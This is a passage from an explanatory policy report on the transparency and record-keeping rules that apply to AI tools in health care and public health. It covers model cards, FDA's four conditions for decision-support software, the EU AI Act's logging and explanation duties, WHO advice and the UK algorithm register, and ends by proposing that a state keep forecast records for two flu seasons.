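The share of users who open a model card is a poor measure of its value, because one reader can act for many. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 clinicians, and only two members of its purchasing committee read the card for a new risk score. If those two notice that the score predicts the cost of care instead of illness, and the hospital rejects it, their reading has protected every patient the tool would have scored. The commercial algorithm that underrated the needs of Black patients had this fault.

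This argument could justify almost any unread document, so it needs evidence that somebody has used the cards this way. Bonta showed that hospitals want information about their tools, but he gave no example of a hospital changing a purchase because of a card. ONC's point about missing research is also weak, because the duty had been in force for less than a year when ONC published its proposal, hardly long enough to run and publish a study. ONC could have asked developers to count how often each type of user opened a card, and asked hospitals whether a card had led them to reject or adjust a tool.

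Busy clinicians were probably the wrong main audience for the card. Most participants in the citation experiments didn't open the sources either, even when the answers were wrong. Purchasers have more time and can refuse to buy the product. Someone also needs to check that the card is accurate. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a healthcare AI developer over false claims to providers about its products.

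Developers may keep publishing the cards voluntarily, and hospitals and health departments can still demand the same 31 attributes in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a county health department that buys one licence has much less bargaining power, so the end of a general rule is likely to affect it more.

### FDA and independent review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A federal law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, makes a minor correction to one that FDA had issued on 6 January. To stay outside device regulation, the software must meet all four conditions:

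1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables them to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

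For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that developers tell the professional, in the software or its labelling, what the tool is for and which inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, which data it relies on and how it performed in validation studies. The output should show any missing or unexpected values in the patient's data. This goes further than a model card, because some of the information is about a single output.

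The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The developer summarises the algorithm's performance and discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The software still fails the fourth condition, and therefore counts as a device, because the professional can't see which parts of the patient's record it used, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

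Software for urgent decisions also counts as a device, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review an explanation of its output. For example, an alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's record is a device no matter how well its developer explains it. FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system, which increases when time is short.

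The four conditions are law, but FDA's advice on how to meet them is not binding, so developers may choose another approach. The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not what professionals do with it. In the trial with deliberately biased models, clinicians could see that the AI relied on irrelevant features, but their accuracy still fell. A tool could therefore satisfy the condition while many of its users accept its mistakes. FDA says that developers may need to test usability in some cases. Such a test would be more convincing if it included wrong recommendations and counted how many of them users rejected.

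### Why population-level tools fall outside both regimes

HTI-1 applied only to tools supplied with certified patient-record software. A FluSight forecast reaches officials through a CDC website, and a restaurant ranking doesn't involve patient records, so developers of such tools never had to supply source attributes.

FDA's guidance focuses on the care of individual patients, and none of its examples is a regional forecast or an outbreak alert. It defines a health professional as someone with a licence, registration or certificate to administer health care, which many epidemiologists, mayors and governors don't have. A forecast of a state's flu admissions contains no recommendation about any patient. Software for planning hospital beds or restaurant inspections wouldn't normally count as a medical device, so its developer doesn't need the exemption and has no reason to meet its conditions.

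Some public health tools come close to clinical care. FDA's four conditions are relevant if a health department's software recommends to a nurse how to treat individual tuberculosis patients, but not if it only estimates how many cases the county will have next month. That estimate could affect far more people, yet neither regime gives anyone a right to know which data produced it.

### The European Union's AI Act

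The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases an organisation's duties on how it uses AI. The strictest duties apply to systems classed as high-risk. In health, these include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care, systems that triage emergency patients, and systems that set prices for health insurance. AI in many medical devices is also high-risk. The Act does not list epidemic forecasts, regional outbreak alerts or research summaries as high-risk, so these duties usually don't apply to them unless they form part of a listed use.

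Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that make their operation traceable to a degree suited to their purpose. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. A hospital's triage system therefore needs a log, but the Act doesn't explicitly require the log to contain a complete copy of the input data. Developers and the organisations that use a system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. A hospital investigating a January triage decision in September could therefore find that the log had been lawfully deleted.

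Article 13 requires developers to give these organisations instructions for use. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and the information users need to interpret its output and to collect and read the logs. Much of this resembles the American model card, but the instructions go to the organisation that runs the system, not to the people it affects.

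Those people have a separate right to an explanation under Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person asks, the organisation must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A woman refused a service by a health authority could use this right if she believes the refusal harms her health or fundamental rights. The right does not cover residents of a town that received fewer vaccines because of a forecast, since nobody made a decision about any one of them.

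An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main duties on high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the change took effect on 27 July 2026. The right to an explanation is in another chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

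### WHO's advice and a public register

The World Health Organization's discussion paper *Artificial intelligence and evidence-informed policy* (2026) fits public health more closely. It covers governments' use of AI to analyse health problems and choose policies. The paper notes that research on AI for health policy has lagged far behind research on clinical tasks, and it calls for documented assumptions, traceable inputs and reasons that others can review.

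WHO advises governments to assess a tool's likely social effects and run a pilot before deploying it. It also recommends reviewing where the data came from, testing for bias, requiring a person's approval at set points, and auditing the tool after deployment. It advises people to treat AI findings as provisional and to combine automatic searches with human checking when summarizing evidence. As a warning, WHO describes a Dutch government algorithm for assessing child care benefits that led to racial profiling and false accusations against thousands of families.

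These WHO recommendations cover more of the steps between data and decision than the American rules did, but no government has to follow them. They also don't specify which files an agency should keep, how long it should keep them or who may see them. CDC's advice to save prompts and track outputs is narrower but easier to carry out, because an analyst knows exactly what to store.

Governments can also disclose their systems in a public register. The United Kingdom publishes records of algorithmic tools under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In one record, the Food Standards Agency describes a tool that predicts the hygiene ratings of food businesses, so that local authorities can decide which ones to inspect first. A café owner or customer can learn from the record that the tool exists, what it is for and which agency is responsible. Like a model card, however, the record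 describes the tool only in general, so it doesn't show why a particular café is near the bottom of the inspection list.

### Which links in the chain no rule covers

The table shows the closest binding requirement for each of the eight links between an original health record and a decision, including requirements that the EU has postponed.

| Link | Closest requirement | What can still be missing |
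|---|---|---|
| Original record | Data standards for high-risk systems in the AI Act | A way back from a published count to individual records |
| Agency report | ONC's criterion for sending electronic case reports | When each hospital's count arrived and which case definition it used |
| Cleaned dataset | AI Act documentation of how developers prepared training data | Changes to the data that the system uses each week |
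| Data snapshot | None | The data as they stood when the system ran |
| Code and model version | AI Act technical documentation | The exact version behind one output of any system that is not high-risk |
| Output | AI Act logs | The complete output, unless the developer chooses to log it |
| Human edit | None | The text or number before and after, and the reason for the change |
| Decision | AI Act right to an explanation | The reasons for decisions about whole populations |

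HTI-5 leaves the second link largely unchanged. ONC kept the criteria that require certified software to be able to send case reports, cancer registry data and health care surveys to public health agencies. The National Law Review explains that ONC did so partly because many public health systems are not ready for the newer data format. These criteria ensure that a hospital's software can send a report, but they don't require the health department to record which reports had arrived before it ran a forecast.

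The AI Act covers more of the links between an output and its data and methods than the American rules do, but only for high-risk systems. The detailed technical documentation goes to regulators, not to the officials who use the output. The Act requires that people be able to override a high-risk system but, surprisingly, has no general rule that they must record what they changed and why.

The state health department that forecasts flu admissions every Wednesday could comply with all of these rules and still be unable to explain in March why it sent no alert in January. The voluntary checklists for health estimates and epidemic forecasts would not solve this problem either, because they apply to published studies. A state government could solve most of it with a short rule. For every forecast the department uses in a public decision, it would have to keep the input data as they stood when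 it made the forecast, the model version, the full output, any edits and the decision for at least two flu seasons.
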